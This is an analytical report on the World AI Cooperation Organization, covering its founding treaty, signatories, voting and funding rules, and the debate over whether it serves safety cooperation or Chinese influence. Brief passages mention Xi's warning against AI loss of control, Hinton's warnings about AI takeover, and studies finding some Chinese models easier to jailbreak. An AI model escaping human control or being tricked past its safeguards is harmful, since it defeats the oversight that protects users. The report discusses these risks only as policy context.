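# The World AI Cooperation Organization and careers in multilateral AI governance

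## From Li Qiang's proposal to a signed treaty, and how governments responded

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding treaty, the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization ("the Agreement"), and the Chinese government now counts 38 founding members. China ratified the Agreement on 6 November 2026. As of early December, no other state seems to have ratified it, and WAICO's members are still setting up the organization.

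A state that signs a treaty signals that it means to join and must not undermine the treaty in the meantime, but it is not yet bound by the terms. The state then ratifies the treaty, formally consenting to be bound, usually after a vote in its legislature. The treaty enters into force, or takes legal effect, once enough states have ratified it, and each treaty sets its own threshold. China uses "founding member" to mean a state that signed the Agreement early. On present evidence, 37 of the 38 founding members have not bound themselves to its terms.

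### The bodies that already dealt with AI between states

WAICO is one of several new international bodies working on AI. In August 2025, a month after Li's proposal, the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all 193 member states. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), describes how both began work. In its first report, the 40-member panel put the US share of computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75% and China's at 15%. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they said this would politicize the evidence. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, but it has no mandate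 beyond that meeting.

While preparing for Geneva, the organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, meaning the training, technology access and technical help that let a country develop and use AI itself. Most of the other groups put safety first. China's offer of WAICO, a body devoted largely to capacity building, therefore matched what many governments had just asked for.

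The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles in 2019 and hosts the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which began in June 2020. GPAI's members, which do not include China, commit to human rights and democratic values. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a note from SESEC, a European standards project in China, calls WAICO a "developing-country-oriented counterpart" to GPAI. But Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to GPAI and have also signed the Agreement.

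Governments have also met at a series of AI summits, first at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. These summits produce declarations without legal force. China attended the first and signed its declaration. National AI safety institutes are government bodies that test frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time), and a network of them first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The network includes Kenya, which has also signed the Agreement, but not China.

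None of these bodies has its own founding treaty. GPAI has been an intergovernmental body for six years, but the "first" in the headline of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) can be defended if it means the first founded by its own treaty.

### From the 2023 initiative to the signing

The idea for WAICO grew out of earlier Chinese diplomacy. In October 2023 China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative, in which it asked states to "respect other countries' national sovereignty" when supplying AI products abroad, as The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* recounts. In 2024 China followed with a capacity-building plan meant to narrow the AI divide, the gap between countries that have AI skills, computing power and models and those that don't.

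Li proposed the organization on 26 July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported that he named machine hallucinations, deepfakes and AI proliferation as risks, called existing governance fragmented, and said China was willing to contribute more "Chinese solutions". The proposal included few details. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported that Ma Zhaoxu of the foreign ministry said the new body would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join.

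On the same day, China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as a "thirteen-point road map". Most of the points are about development. China calls on governments to seize AI's opportunities together, support innovation, and spread AI through industry and the public sector. It also asks them to build digital infrastructure, keep the innovation ecosystem open, supply good data, and deal with AI's energy use. Four other points cover common standards, the UN's Global Digital Compact (a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation), capacity building, and governance that includes companies, researchers and civil society alongside states.

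One point of the thirteen is about safety, and it is fairly specific. In it China asks governments to:

- assess risks in good time and work towards a widely accepted safety framework
- sort AI systems by level of risk, and test them
- share information about threats and prepare for emergencies
- fund research that makes models safer and easier to explain
- make AI services traceable, so that misuse is easier to pursue

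Much of this resembles Western safety frameworks. But the plan doesn't limit what developers may build, and it includes no way to check compliance.

On 1 November 2025 President Xi Jinping presented the proposal to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Gyeongju, South Korea. The US president did not attend the session. Xi hoped that WAICO would supply "public goods" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Chinese officials were still speaking of preparations on 17 June 2026, a month before the signing.

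Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China on 16 July, the day before WAIC 2026 opened. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists other signatories including deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, and a deputy chief of staff from the Kremlin. The ministry describes WAICO as an independent organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Xi announced its creation the next day, calling it China's answer to the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. He also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The Next Web notes that nobody has independently confirmed that figure.

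The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations attended the conference, so many governments presumably came to Shanghai but did not sign the treaty.

Eight more states signed two weeks later, at lower-key occasions. Dominica's ambassador signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam followed on 31 July. Going by the ministry's notice, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), only Brunei and Togo sent ministers; the rest signed through their embassies in Beijing.

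SESEC's list has 37 states. By mid-August the South China Morning Post was reporting 38, a figure The Next Web repeated, and the foreign ministry gave the same total on 9 November. Neither The Next Web nor the ministry names the thirty-eighth state. After a quick start, the total did not change from August to November, which may be more telling than the missing name.

China's legislature voted to ratify the Agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China had been the first to do so (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua, 2026). His remarks suggest that WAICO was some way from working normally. The Next Web had written in the summer that the secretariat was already in place in Shanghai, but Guo still spoke of a preparatory process and of turning WAICO into a functioning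 entity.

Guo also described the work differently from Ma, who had put guidelines first in July 2025. Guo spoke of practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, reversing the order in which China first presented the idea. This may be only a change of emphasis, since Guo also wants WAICO to help build a "just and reasonable" system of global governance.

### Who signed and who did not

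SESEC's list, sorted by date of signature, looks like this. SESEC counts Russia under Asia and Georgia under Europe.

| Region | Signed 16 July 2026 | Signed 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (16) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
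| Latin America, Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

SESEC cites a Chinese institute's estimate that the 37 account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. China has 1.4 billion of those people.

Ten of the first 29 signatories were African, and Africa is now the second-largest group on the list. Speakers at a meeting a week after the signing said that WAICO had no Western and few African participants, according to a summary by Tanner and colleagues. They were right about the West but understated African participation.

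The 37 named signatories do not include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia, Singapore or any member state of the European Union. The gaps among developing countries are perhaps more interesting, because WAICO is intended for them. Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico, Argentina, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are absent, though one of them could be the unnamed thirty-eighth signatory. BRICS, the group of large emerging economies in which China is the biggest, also split. Brazil, Russia, South Africa, Ethiopia, Iran and Indonesia signed with China, while India, Egypt and the Emirates did not.

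A missing signature is weak evidence of a government's view of WAICO. Any state can join later, and WAICO's Council, where member states make decisions, may admit non-members as observers. A government that has not signed may be opposed, undecided, or waiting to see whether the organization achieves anything.

### Why Kazakhstan and others signed

Kazakhstan's President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev gave his reasons in person at the opening of WAIC 2026. He praised Xi's idea of a "community of common destiny" and said that AI governance should cover the whole chain, from semiconductors and data centres to ethics and education, according to Vremya's *Токаев выступил на Всемирной конференции по искусственному интеллекту* (2026). He regretted the lack of trust between the major powers and suggested that AI could support early-warning systems and preventive diplomacy. He also offered to host the new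 organization's first meeting in Astana, according to Bland's *Tokayev Offers Astana to Host New Global AI Body's First Meeting* (2026).

Three weeks earlier Kazakhstan had also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of states that aims to secure supply chains for AI, semiconductors and critical minerals. It is the only country known to belong to both. Assel Bitabar explains the decision in *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and the government wants AI to become an export industry as well as a tool of administration, but it cannot produce the technology itself. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first came late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. Chinese suppliers provide other parts of the technology,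 and one of them, 01.AI, is Kazakhstan's partner in building a national language model.

Tokayev said in Shanghai that no country should remain only a consumer of AI. In *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*, an opinion piece in The Astana Times, Alekeyev (2026) interprets the double membership as a division of roles that gives Washington a platform for its norms and Beijing an institutional presence. This interpretation is sympathetic to Kazakhstan, but it fits what the country has done.

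Belarus framed its decision differently. In *Development under control*, the state newspaper SB News presented WAICO as a step towards fair control of AI for human safety.

Brazil, Indonesia and Serbia are harder to place in a Chinese camp. France invited Brazil to the G7 summit at Évian as a partner country a month before the signing. Serbia hosted a GPAI summit in Belgrade in December 2024. Indonesia chose the minister who coordinates economic policy as its signatory, which at least suggests that its government saw WAICO as an economic matter.

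### The United States and its partners

Before Li spoke, the US government had set out its general view of international AI efforts in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. The government wrote that too many of these efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for surveillance. It named the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for digital technology) among the bodies active on AI. It proposed arguing inside such bodies for approaches that favour innovation and counter authoritarian influence, and did not propose leaving them.

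The American tone hardened that September, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. Even so, Katie Strickland of the White House science office spoke at the Global Dialogue in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that she talked about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty.

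The best evidence on WAICO itself is a leaked draft letter. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had prepared it for the 35 signatories of its "AI Opportunity Statement", a June declaration of common purpose signed by the Pax Silica members and some other countries. The Jerusalem Post published the story as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. According to the draft, Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones, and "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." An unnamed US official told Reuters that the point was "you can't have it both ways". The department declined to comment on the document. China's embassy in Washington said that it opposed politicizing trade and technology.

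Fortune's *The US government wants allies to pick a side* (2026) describes the draft letter as "explicitly designed" to starve China of chips, models and minerals. That may well be its purpose, but neither China nor WAICO appears in the text. As of 9 November, according to Alekeyev, the department had still not sent it. The United States has therefore not formally demanded that anybody stay out of WAICO, although any government thinking of joining will have read the news.

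Washington's partners have mostly shown their position by what they joined. The United Kingdom and Japan were among the seven founders of Pax Silica in December 2025, and the European Union signed its declaration in June 2026. No published rule makes either step a bar to joining WAICO, as Kazakhstan's case shows. At the Global Dialogue, the EU's representative, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. He was speaking about AI governance in general, so we can infer little about the EU's view of WAICO. India has put its efforts into other forums. It is a GPAI member, hosted the AI summit of February 2026 and took part at Évian as a partner country.

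### António Guterres in Shanghai

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and spoke at WAIC the next day. According to Xinhua, he called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

This was useful to Beijing because it placed the head of the UN at the founding of a body outside the UN system. But Xinhua, a state news agency, chose which of his remarks to report. The remark about a seat for every nation is close to the case Guterres had made for the UN's own Global Dialogue in Geneva ten days earlier, and it applies to a group of 38 as much as to a group of seven. His attendance does not commit the UN's member states, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so WAICO will have to settle its working relations with the UN under his successor.

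## What the founding treaty lets the organization do

Under the Agreement, WAICO can run programmes, raise money and help governments bring their AI rules closer together. It apparently has no power to make a government or company build AI differently. The most detailed account of the articles comes from Konstantinos Magliveras, professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, who analysed them in August 2026.

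### Purposes, functions and the limit to civilian AI

Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes. The first is to develop and apply AI in a human-centred way, so that everyone can use it. The second is to expand international cooperation and create fair conditions for AI development. The third is to narrow the AI divide by widening access to AI technologies and services. The fourth is to help states deal with AI's risks together and to promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a shorter summary from the RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists much the same aims.

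Article 3 limits all this to civilian AI. WAICO's remit therefore excludes autonomous weapons and other military uses, which the UN General Assembly has addressed in separate resolutions. Magliveras describes no test for telling civilian from military AI, though many systems serve both purposes. For example, both an army's hackers and a bank's engineers can use a model that finds software flaws, and the Council may one day have to decide whether WAICO can discuss such a model.

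The same article lists six functions:

- run a platform that matches the supply of AI with demand among member states
- cooperate on capacity building
- align and coordinate members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, build consensus on policy, and share good practice
- cooperate on AI science and technology, and encourage open-source development, in which anyone may use and modify the software
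- promote global AI governance, and bring it closer to the process at the UN
- cooperate with other international organizations

Magliveras remarks that the six functions overlap with the purposes, and they mostly do, but none is specific to the purpose concerning risk. WAICO could still work on safety through governance rules and standards, or through its cooperation with the UN, if its members want it to. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists "ensuring that AI is beneficial, safe and fair" among WAICO's aims, but none of the functions would allow it to ensure that.

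The work priorities have the same slant. SESEC lists three, and none is devoted to safety. The first is capacity building through policy exchanges, training, technological cooperation and joint research. The second is the matching platform, which is supposed to produce practical results and advance "AI+" initiatives, a Chinese term for putting AI to use across the economy. For example, a health ministry that wants diagnostic software might use the platform to find a company that sells it. China has by far the largest AI industry of any signatory, so many of the sellers would presumably be Chinese. The third priority is support for the UN, including its Global Digital Compact and its development goals.

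### Three ratifications, and how states join

Under Article 15, the Agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. China was the first to ratify it. Its legislature's decision, as published in Beijing Daily, is one sentence long and contains no reservation (a statement by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty).

Russian Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin has since signed a decree accepting the Agreement, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026), and the government published the decree on 18 November. In treaty law, acceptance has the same effect as ratification, and governments often use it where their own law doesn't require a vote in parliament. The decree also instructs the Russian foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, as Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026) reported. Russia's consent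 probably counts only from that notice. China is still the only state known to have ratified in the strict sense, but once Russia gives notice, the Agreement should need the consent of only one more state, which could be any of the other 36 founding members.

A low threshold lets WAICO start early, and Magliveras assumes this is why the drafters chose it. He also warns that if few states follow the first three, WAICO will be a world organization in name only, and some members may think about leaving. Signatures don't prevent this, because only states that have consented to be bound count as members.

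Article 10 opens membership to every state and sets no criteria. A state that did not sign the treaty can join later by acceding to it. But the Council has to approve applications, so membership is not quite open to all. Magliveras mentions no grounds on which the Council must accept or refuse an applicant.

A member can leave easily under Article 17, by giving written notice and naming a date at least a year ahead. It must still meet the obligations it has already taken on, including unpaid contributions. A founding member that has not ratified doesn't need to give notice, since it can simply decline to ratify. A government worried about the American reaction has therefore committed itself to very little so far by signing, and ratifying would commit it to little more than a year's membership and its contributions.

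### The Council and its votes

Article 5 gives WAICO two organs, a Council and a Secretariat that carries out the Council's decisions. The Council meets in plenary session every year and elects a Chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". That wording favours rotating the post among regions but doesn't require it. Magliveras found no details of the Chairperson's powers and expects the Council to settle them in its rules of procedure. The Council can also create subsidiary bodies and working groups, and its observers may include intergovernmental organizations as well as states.

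Under Article 7, the Council can make decisions only when it has a quorum, meaning at least two-thirds of all members are present. It first tries to reach consensus, which normally means that nobody present formally objects. It votes only if consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", and a proposal then needs two-thirds of the members present and voting.

This table shows the results for three members (the minimum), for the 29 original signatories and for all 38 founding members, if each had ratified. It assumes one vote per member and no abstentions.

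| Members | Quorum | Yes votes needed at quorum | Yes votes needed if all attend | No votes that block if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras gives lower figures, writing that 13 votes would carry a decision among 29 members and one vote would carry it among three. He seems to have rounded down where the rule requires rounding up. Two-thirds of 29 is 19⅓, so 20 members must attend. Two-thirds of 20 is 13⅓, so 14 must vote yes. With three members, the quorum is two, and both must vote yes because one vote is only half.

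One vote could still be enough in a case he doesn't discuss. International bodies usually count an abstaining state as present but not voting, so if two of three members attend and one abstains, the other can pass a proposal alone. In a larger Council, if 26 of 38 members attend and eight abstain, 12 of the remaining 18 votes are enough, so fewer than a third of the members could decide for all of them. The Council could prevent this by defining "voting" differently in its rules of procedure.

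Magliveras's broader concern still holds after the correction. He says that with three members WAICO would amount to a bilateral arrangement, and two states could indeed take every decision. They could do so while the Council is adopting its rules of procedure, financial regulations and scale of contributions, leaving later members with arrangements they had no part in making. A government that cares how WAICO works therefore has a reason to ratify early, or at least to follow the drafting closely.

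The voting rule gives China no special position. Magliveras describes no veto and no weighting of votes by population or money. In a full Council of 38, China would need 12 other members to block a proposal and 25 to pass one. The same 13 states could also prevent a decision by staying away, because the remaining 25 would be one short of a quorum. A single member can delay a decision somewhat by objecting while the Council seeks consensus, but only until the Council concludes that it has tried hard enough. It is unclear who judges that.

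### Who pays

The Council sets each member's annual contribution under Article 9. It starts from the member's class in the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail, and may also consider the member's level of development and ability to pay. The UPU has ten ordinary classes and an extra one for the least developed members. Traditionally, the top class has counted as 50 units, the lowest ordinary class as one, and the least developed class as half a unit, so a member in the top class has paid the UPU 100 times as much as one in the least developed class.

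The scale determines how members split the budget, but not how large the budget is. China's share would also depend heavily on who else ratifies. Suppose China pays 50 units and the other members pay an average of five. With 38 members, the total is 235 units and China pays about 21%. With three members, the total is 60 units and China pays about 83%. On a $20 million budget, China would pay a little over $4 million in the first case and nearly $17 million in the second. These figures are illustrative, since the Council has yet to adopt a scale or a budget.

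Besides contributions, WAICO may accept funds from governments, international organizations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve the funds, and they must not restrict or distort WAICO's purposes and functions. Under Article 9, an AI company could therefore help pay for the organization that is meant to coordinate AI rules, but the Council would have to judge whether a particular gift distorted WAICO's purposes or functions.

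Magliveras presumes that "governments" here means governments outside the membership. If so, China could not use this route to add to its assessed contribution, though Chinese companies could use it to contribute. Otherwise, China could pay for most of WAICO's work, regardless of its assessed share. China might also give support in kind, such as premises, staff or computing power. The UPU formula is therefore a poor guide to how much China will spend, and the budget, once there is one, will show only part of that spending.

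The third source of funding is "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects". Magliveras takes this to mean that WAICO may sell services to members, non-members and other organizations. He finds it unclear why the drafters chose the Universal Postal Union as their model. They may have chosen it because it also combines members' contributions with voluntary funds and fees for services, as WAICO intends to.

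### Powers granted and powers missing

| Power | Position under the articles Magliveras discusses |
|---|---|
| Run training, research and matching programmes | Granted (Article 3) |
| Coordinate members' AI rules and standards | Granted, by alignment and consensus (Article 3) |
| Create subsidiary bodies and working groups | Granted (Articles 5 and 6) |
| Set members' contributions and accept outside money | Granted (Article 9) |
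| Approve new members | Granted (Article 10) |
| Make AI rules that bind members | No express power |
| Inspect laboratories or data centres | None described |
| Test AI models | None described |
| Require reports of AI incidents | None described |
| Settle disputes between members | None described |

Magliveras discusses nine articles of an agreement that has at least 17, so the last four rows are based on what he doesn't mention. His silence is fairly strong evidence that the agreement has no provisions on inspection, testing or incident reporting. He asks whether WAICO could become the world's AI regulator, and a lawyer asking that would be unlikely to leave out a power to inspect. His silence is weaker evidence on disputes, because treaties often cover them in a short clause near the end, and he had little reason to mention one.

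He is more optimistic about binding rules than the articles seem to justify. He suggests that WAICO might produce "hard law", meaning rules that states must obey, by issuing binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty. The UN would then find it difficult to exclude WAICO from its own discussions. As he notes, nobody at the UN is negotiating a treaty to regulate AI, so a body that did make binding rules would have little competition.

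An international organization has only the powers its members give it and those it needs to do its job, so calling the Council the decision-making body doesn't settle what its decisions can require. Members clearly have to pay their contributions. But WAICO's functions on AI are to align, coordinate, promote and share, and it is hard to read those verbs as a power to impose rules on a state that voted against them. According to SESEC, WAICO also upholds respect for national sovereignty, which makes that reading even harder to support. Members could later agree on a separate treaty with binding rules, but each would have to consent again.

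Voluntary arrangements could also make up for some of the missing powers. The Council could, for example, set up a working group on model testing or invite members to report incidents to one another, and WAICO's functions look broad enough to allow this. But WAICO seems to have no way to compel members to take part, and its members could not give it authority over American companies in any case, because the United States has not joined.

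### What exists so far

WAICO's members have made public little about the organization beyond its host city. SESEC wrote in August that WAICO was still finalizing its leadership and governance. Neither SESEC's note nor the foreign ministry's remarks of 9 November, as Cao and Sun reported them, name a head of the Secretariat or give a budget. The delay is partly due to the treaty. The Council does not legally exist until the Agreement enters into force, so nobody can yet adopt a budget under Article 9. In the meantime, China is presumably paying for most of the preparations.

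Xi's promises of July 2026 are more concrete. Besides the 5,000 training places over five years, he announced cooperation centres and a weather-warning system. The training places are for developing countries in general, but even if they all went to the other 37 founding members, each would get only about 27 a year. That is enough to make a difference in a small ministry but not to close an AI divide.

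The Chinese government made these promises, and nothing in the articles Magliveras describes obliges China to keep them or to work through WAICO. China also doesn't need a treaty to train foreign officials. If the courses begin next year, they will be evidence about Chinese aid, but they will be evidence about WAICO only if its Secretariat runs them.

The organization's first test will probably be administrative. At its first meeting, which will be in Astana if members accept President Tokayev's offer, the Council will have to elect a Chairperson, write its rules of procedure and decide who pays what.

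## Safety cooperation or Chinese influence: the arguments tested

WAICO has no programmes, budget or votes to judge it by, so arguments about its purpose rely on the treaty, the list of signatories and China's record elsewhere. Some people see it as a place where governments could cooperate on AI safety, and others see it as an instrument of Chinese influence. Another group sees it mainly as a development body, or as a club in which poorer countries can agree on a position before going to the UN.

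### A venue for safety work

One of WAICO's four purposes is to help states deal with AI's risks together, and Chinese leaders talk about those risks more than they used to. At WAIC 2026 Xi said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In September China's main standards committee for cybersecurity and AI warned that AI might improve itself beyond what humans can foresee or control. Both statements appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence, was looking for encouraging statements.

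Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies is more cautious in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments. She thinks this was Xi's first known warning about loss of control over AI specifically. But "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology, and she isn't sure that China's leaders share the worries of Western safety researchers. In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests that Chinese officials take these risks more seriously now that Chinese models are close to the frontier. This would explain the timing of Xi's warning, and the concern could still be sincere.

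The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton also argued for international safety work at WAIC 2025. He compared humanity to someone raising a tiger cub, who has to make sure it won't kill them when it grows up, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. Outlook Business reported that he supported an international consortium on emerging risks. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, reported in its *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) that he also met officials from China's science ministry and told them safety was a promising area for cooperation. None of this amounts to an endorsement of WAICO, about which China had published almost nothing at the time. A 2025 editorial in *Nature* urged other countries to engage with China on AI governance, but it too appeared months before there was a treaty to assess.

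Veronika Blablová of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies thinks WAICO could play a more modest role by encouraging more rigorous testing of Chinese models. In the institute's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), she cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. These models are spreading anyway because they are cheap and their licences are permissive, so better testing would benefit users everywhere.

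This wouldn't require American participation. Governments could ask Chinese suppliers for test results before buying through WAICO's matching platform. But Blablová raises the possibility at the end of a comment that is mostly about Chinese diplomacy and technology exports, and none of WAICO's published work priorities is about safety.

Cooperation on frontier AI would be much harder. It would need the governments that host the main developers, a way to share test results (including embarrassing ones), and a way to check that everyone keeps their promises. WAICO includes China but not the United States. China's Action Plan proposed shared platforms for mutually recognized safety tests and a system for sharing information about threats. However, the treaty doesn't seem to provide for either, and Concordia AI noted that no government body had publicly taken responsibility for carrying out the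 plan.

### Where the US–China talks stand

The main alternative is direct talks between Washington and Beijing. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

In September the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese government promised it "in" November. It is unclear whether that exchange took place.

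After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The reported agreement is broader than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the account comes from an American official, who described no way of checking compliance. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

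In Shenzhen, Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The United States is therefore very unlikely to join WAICO under Trump, but he is evidently willing to talk to China about some of the same risks.

| What frontier cooperation would need | WAICO | US–China talks |
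|---|---|---|
| Governments that host the main developers | China only | Both |
| Shared test results | Nothing agreed | Nothing announced |
| Communication about incidents | Nothing agreed | Channel agreed in September 2026 |
| Ways to check compliance | None described | None announced |
| A voice for other countries | Yes | No |

The bilateral US–China talks are slightly ahead of WAICO on frontier AI. They also cover military AI, which WAICO's treaty excludes, but they exclude all other countries. If a Chinese model failed dangerously, a Kenyan ministry using the same model would have no right to hear about it through the US–China channel, and WAICO has no arrangement for telling it either. WAICO could usefully fill that gap if its members wanted it to.

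### Three routes to Chinese influence

Michael Caster heads the Global China programme at ARTICLE 19, which defends free expression. He argues in the CEIAS collection that China promotes a model of digital governance based on state sovereignty and "functionally unencumbered by international human rights law". He thinks WAICO could make China's approach seem normal to its members, who would then promote it in more influential places. He doesn't expect WAICO to replace existing bodies.

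Basu's *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, likewise calls China's UN diplomacy and its technology exports "two sides of the same coin". In his view, the exports increase China's material power, and the diplomacy helps make state control of AI look legitimate. The official language gives this view some support. Ludovika's *WAICO emerges* (2026), a commentary from a Hungarian university publisher, notes that none of the statements on WAICO discussed human rights. The treaty's stated purposes don't seem to mention them either.

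Other countries seek influence too. Basu himself notes that the United States shaped the rules of the internet to reflect its values and benefit its companies. The important question is whether WAICO would give China anything it doesn't already have, and critics have suggested three ways it might.

**Votes at the UN.** Basu expects China to build a preliminary consensus inside WAICO and use it to coordinate positions at the UN. The 38 founding members make up about a fifth of the General Assembly, so their votes would be useful but far short of a majority.

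China has already done better than that without WAICO. In July 2024 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity building with more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States, according to Fudan Development Institute's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*. China and Zambia also co-chair a group on the subject, which Basu says has eighty countries and UN entities as members. WAICO could add a permanent staff and a yearly meeting, but there is no evidence yet that members coordinate their votes through it.

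A unanimous resolution also does not show how these countries would vote on something contested, such as human rights language. Basu thinks developing countries are unlikely to adopt China's views wholesale. He also wrote in May that they had not backed China's new institutions, but dozens of them have since done so, at least by signing.

**Technical standards.** WAICO's members could align their standards with Chinese ones. Chinese companies could then sell to them without changing their products, while competitors would have to adapt theirs. The evidence that China can gain influence this way is fairly strong, but it concerns other organizations. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reports that Chinese companies helped shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance, which many developing countries then adopted. China also led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving after a workshop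 in Shanghai.

All the major car-making powers supported the driving rules, so a rule that China drafts doesn't necessarily favour China alone. The Action Plan also directs work on AI standards to existing bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union. WAICO would probably matter most as a place to gather support before those bodies meet.

**Adoption of Chinese models.** Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, calls WAICO "a pathway for pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack", meaning the chips, cloud services and models on which applications run. For example, WAICO might train officials to use Chinese models and then match their ministry with a Chinese supplier. The ministry would build its services on that supplier's technology and later find it expensive to switch. Blablová thinks that norms might spread more through the technology than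 through documents.

Chinese models are popular. Digital Watch's *China gains ground in global AI race* reports that even US companies such as Pinterest and Airbnb use them. Neither company needed an intergovernmental body to find them. The evidence that these models spread Chinese norms is weaker. Some reflect official Chinese positions on sensitive subjects, and one test cited by Semafor suggested that an assistant built on DeepSeek could bring China's view of Taiwan into answers about chip policy. However, many of the models are open-weight, so users can download their parameters and change their behaviour.

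Two WAICO signatories are being careful. Tanzania's technology commission is developing a national model that lets start-ups use either Chinese or American technology. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants that was trained on government data and runs on an IBM mainframe.

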